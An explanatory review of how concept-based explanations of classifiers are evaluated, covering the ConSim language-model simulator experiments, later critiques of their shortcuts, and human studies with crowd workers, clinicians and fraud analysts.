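Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had language models make the predictions instead. Running 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini cost about \$7.

Each experiment has up to three phases. GPT-4o-mini first receives a description of the task and, in most versions, the concepts that matter most for each class. It may then receive 20 texts with the classifier's predictions, and sometimes the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for 20 new texts. This last phase never includes explanations, because an explanation of a prediction can reveal the prediction.

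The classifier had labelled half of the texts wrongly. Without this balance, a simulator could score 95% on a classifier that is right 95% of the time just by labelling every text correctly. With it, the score is

$$\tfrac12\,a_{\text{right}}+\tfrac12\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of the classifier's right and wrong answers that the simulator reproduces. Perfect labelling now scores only 0.5.

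Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts in a classifier's activations: non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which COCKATIEL also uses, sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis (ICA), principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). One baseline treated single neurons as concepts, and another gave no explanation. The texts were short biographies of people in ten occupations, two collections of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. Listing the words that activated a concept most was the most successful way to describe it.

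Scores on different datasets are not comparable, so the researchers compared each pair of methods under identical conditions and counted wins, counting a tie as half a win. The resulting ranks are below, where 1 is best.

| Explanation | All | Biographies | IMDB reviews | Rotten Tomatoes reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
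| ICA | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Single neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| None | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF came first on every dataset, but it needs non-negative activations, so the researchers could use it on only two of their five classifiers. On the IMDB reviews, giving no explanation worked better than four of the five extraction methods. SVD came last overall, although it did well on several measures of faithfulness. This is expected, because SVD rebuilds the activations with the smallest possible squared error for a given number of concepts, whether or not the concepts mean anything to a reader.

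NMF also ranked first in a smaller set of experiments with two Gemini models. Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

A more serious problem was that explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with and without explanations, which suggested that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts.

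### High scores without an explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated this shortcut with six text datasets and four newer simulators. When they gave the simulators only a task description and the class names, scores still exceeded 0.7 on several datasets.

A score of 0.7 requires the simulator to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. The simulators therefore made many of the same mistakes as a classifier they knew nothing about. This may be because some of the texts are ambiguous, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's, and others have the wrong label in the dataset.

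Concept explanations generally raised three of the simulators' scores by only one to three percentage points; these simulators' average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations. Individual answers also changed little, with any two types of prompt leading to the same answer for 77% to 90% of texts on average. On the IMDB reviews, the simulators mostly gave the true sentiment, so they matched the classifier only 45% to 53% of the time.

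Very different explanations could produce the same score. In experiments with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, the main SVD concept for "dentist" was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against that class. The sparse autoencoder's concept, which included "Dentistry" and "teeth", counted in favour of the class and is much easier to understand, but both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate a classifier generally lowered the scores.

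Hiding the class names creates another shortcut. If an explanation links Class_0 to "teeth", the simulator can work out that Class_0 means "dentist" and then classify the texts as before. To show this, the researchers added a method whose only concepts are the class names. It contains no information about how the classifier works. But when the names were hidden, it scored at least 0.022 higher than every real method and 0.138 higher than giving no explanation. When the names were visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than giving no explanation.

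By these figures, the simulator also scored 0.116 higher with the sparse autoencoder's explanations than with no explanation when the names were hidden. But in a third of those comparisons, the simulator without an explanation had no example texts either, so it could only guess which class was which. Much of the gain may therefore come from working out which label stands for which class.

When the researchers in the later study reconstructed the original experiments, they found roughly the same order of methods. Sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF again ranked above no explanation, with PCA and SVD near the bottom. However, this ranking combines experiments where names were visible with experiments where they were hidden, so it may partly reflect how clearly each method's words identify a class.

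When names were visible, the sparse autoencoder beat each of the other five methods in 60% to 66% of comparisons, but its average lead was only 0.013 to 0.018, or one to two more correct predictions per 100. The win rates therefore make a small advantage look large. Among the other five methods, only one of the ten pairs differed significantly, so these experiments give little reason to prefer NMF, although they tested a variant rather than the original.

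Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and including a baseline that reveals only the class names. They also recommend reporting effect sizes and separate results for each simulator, and choosing tasks that a language model cannot easily solve from its training alone. The clearest gains did come from emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. With only two classes, however, testing on too many mistakes could let a simulator score well by always giving the opposite of the correct label.

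The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the task without them.

### How many concepts people can handle

In an early study with people, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 online workers and asked most of them to mark which concepts from a list were present in a photograph. A program then added up the marked concepts' weights for each of four classes and took the class with the highest total as the predicted output.

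| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers used only photographs for which a perfect set of marks would lead to the network's prediction, so the errors came from mistakes in recognising concepts. They recommend using at most 32 concepts. This limit mainly reflects participants' preferences, since accuracy was about the same with 8 concepts as with 32. When participants had to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64.

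A program can check whether a table row meets a condition such as "under 25", so readers would not make these recognition errors. They would still have to combine the concepts, which would be hard when XNNTab uses many of them.

Similar studies with text are rare. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, trained a classifier that learns its own concepts and highlights the words related to each. During training, a language model checks whether the concepts are understandable. The researchers recruited 24 people to classify 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, first without help and then with explanations from one of four methods. The participants also rated their confidence.

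| Explanation | Beer: correct | Confidence | News: correct | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx, based on typical training examples | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

These gains are much larger than those of the language-model simulators, but the test was easier. The participants saw an explanation of the prediction they had to guess, including how much each concept contributed to each class. They could therefore work out the answer from the explanation without learning anything about how the model would treat another text. They had also seen the texts once before.

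The lead over COCKATIEL on the beer reviews is only one answer. Each text received three answers per method, so 98.3% and 96.7% correspond to 59 and 58 correct out of 60. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations increase trust, but confidence on the beer reviews was slightly higher with no explanation.

### Accuracy without understanding

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided both problems by using an artificial task and making people learn from examples. They showed 200 people wavy curves and told them that an AI had sorted them into two classes. The class depended on whether one short section had an added peak or valley, which was hard to tell apart from the curve's other bumps. A heatmap marked a section of each curve, and the overlap between the marked section and the decisive one varied between groups. Participants practised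 on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

| Overlap with the decisive section | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, while the last two did clearly worse than the group with fully correct heatmaps.

Of the 51 people who saw a perfectly faithful heatmap, 28 got fewer than 80% of the curves right. Among the 23 who did better, only 12 could name the rule afterwards, and 9 described a wrong one. In the group with 55% overlap, whose predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Baer and colleagues did not test concept explanations. Naming the concept "peak" might have helped, since a heatmap shows only where to look.

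### Clinicians and fraud analysts

Research with experts has mostly measured how they rate explanations or how well they do their own jobs. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a text classifier that predicts a person's risk of psychosis from a clinical interview. They asked 28 clinical experts to rate, on a five-point scale, how interpretable different explanations were. A chart of the most influential words averaged 2.18 and a word heatmap 2.50. A chart that grouped the word scores by symptom averaged 3.71, and adding a written summary raised the average to 4.32.

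This is good evidence that clinicians prefer symptoms to single words, although clinicians had helped design the new formats. It does not show that the explanations are faithful or that they would help a clinician predict the classifier's decision on another interview. A separate language model wrote the summaries, so they could be convincing even where they misdescribed how the classifier reached its decision.

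*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) gave three professional fraud analysts explanations from two common methods that score single columns, and measured the speed and accuracy of their decisions. An explanation might improve those decisions by pointing to useful data, even if the analyst still could not predict the model. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts said they wanted explanations that they could check against other data or that matched their team's usual reasoning. The second preference could conflict with faithfulness, because a faithful explanation would not match the team's reasoning if the model used the data in an unusual way.

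*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports two user studies in which the results depended partly on who used the model's interactive features. Excluding participants who never interacted with the model raised performance in the second study but had no comparable effect in the first. Those who did interact may also have been more motivated.

Bento and colleagues designed their fraud surrogate for analysts and other experts who find column-level explanations difficult, but its fidelity scores do not measure whether those experts could predict the model. There seems to be no published study of whether people can predict a tabular model better with concept explanations than without them. A good first study could use an artificial loan table with a rule such as approving only customers who pay rent or have a mortgage, but not both. Neither banking experience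 nor a language model's general knowledge would reveal that rule, so correct predictions would have to come from the examples or the explanation.
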